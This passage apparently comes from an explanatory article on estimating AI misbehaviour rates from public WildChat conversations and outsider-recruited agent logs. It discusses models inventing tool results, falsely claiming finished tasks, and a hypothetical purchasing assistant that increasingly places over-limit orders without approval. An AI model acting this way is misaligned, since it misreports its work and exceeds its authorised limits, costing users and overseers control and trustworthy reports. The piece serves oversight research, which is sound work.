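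This is a good result for data that were two or three years old. In about 64% of comparisons, forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders are further limited because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error for misleading behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

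Some individual estimates were much worse than the average. In a related analysis of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to set a spending cap.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misconduct, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. The researchers don't know whether this means that ordinary chats reveal something about serious misconduct or that both methods mostly measure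 a model's general quality.

The method works least well for agents. Six of the behaviours, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, are the most relevant to agents' work, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. These chats give a model little opportunity to use tools or carry out a long task.

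Like OpenAI's own replays, even a perfect collection of separate chats could reveal the purchasing assistant's 2% rate at launch but not the habit that its notes create afterwards. Estimation error could also hide the drift, because if the true rate in week 12 is 5%, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.44 would be about 2%, the same as at launch.

Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets in which people use agents with tools over several sessions. Studying drift would also require the contents of the memory store after each session and a record of how people responded to the agent's actions. Removing private information would be difficult, because an agent's memory consists largely of names, prices and personal habits. Deleting a supplier's price, for example, would make it impossible to test whether the agent remembers it. Editors could instead give each name and price its own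 invented replacement and use it consistently, which would preserve more of what the agent had learned.

An outside group could also recruit its own users. Suppose it paid 50 offices to use the purchasing assistant for twelve weeks and to allow publication of edited versions of their logs. They would place about 500 over-limit orders in week 12. At a rate of 5%, about 25 would go out without approval, compared with 10 if the rate had stayed at 2%. That difference would be enough to detect drift unless a few offices accounted for most of the cases. The group could register its own forecast and publish the score without the developer's permission, provided the terms of service allowed it. But managers who know that strangers will read their approvals may check orders more carefully than usual, and the assistant would then learn from those more careful checks.
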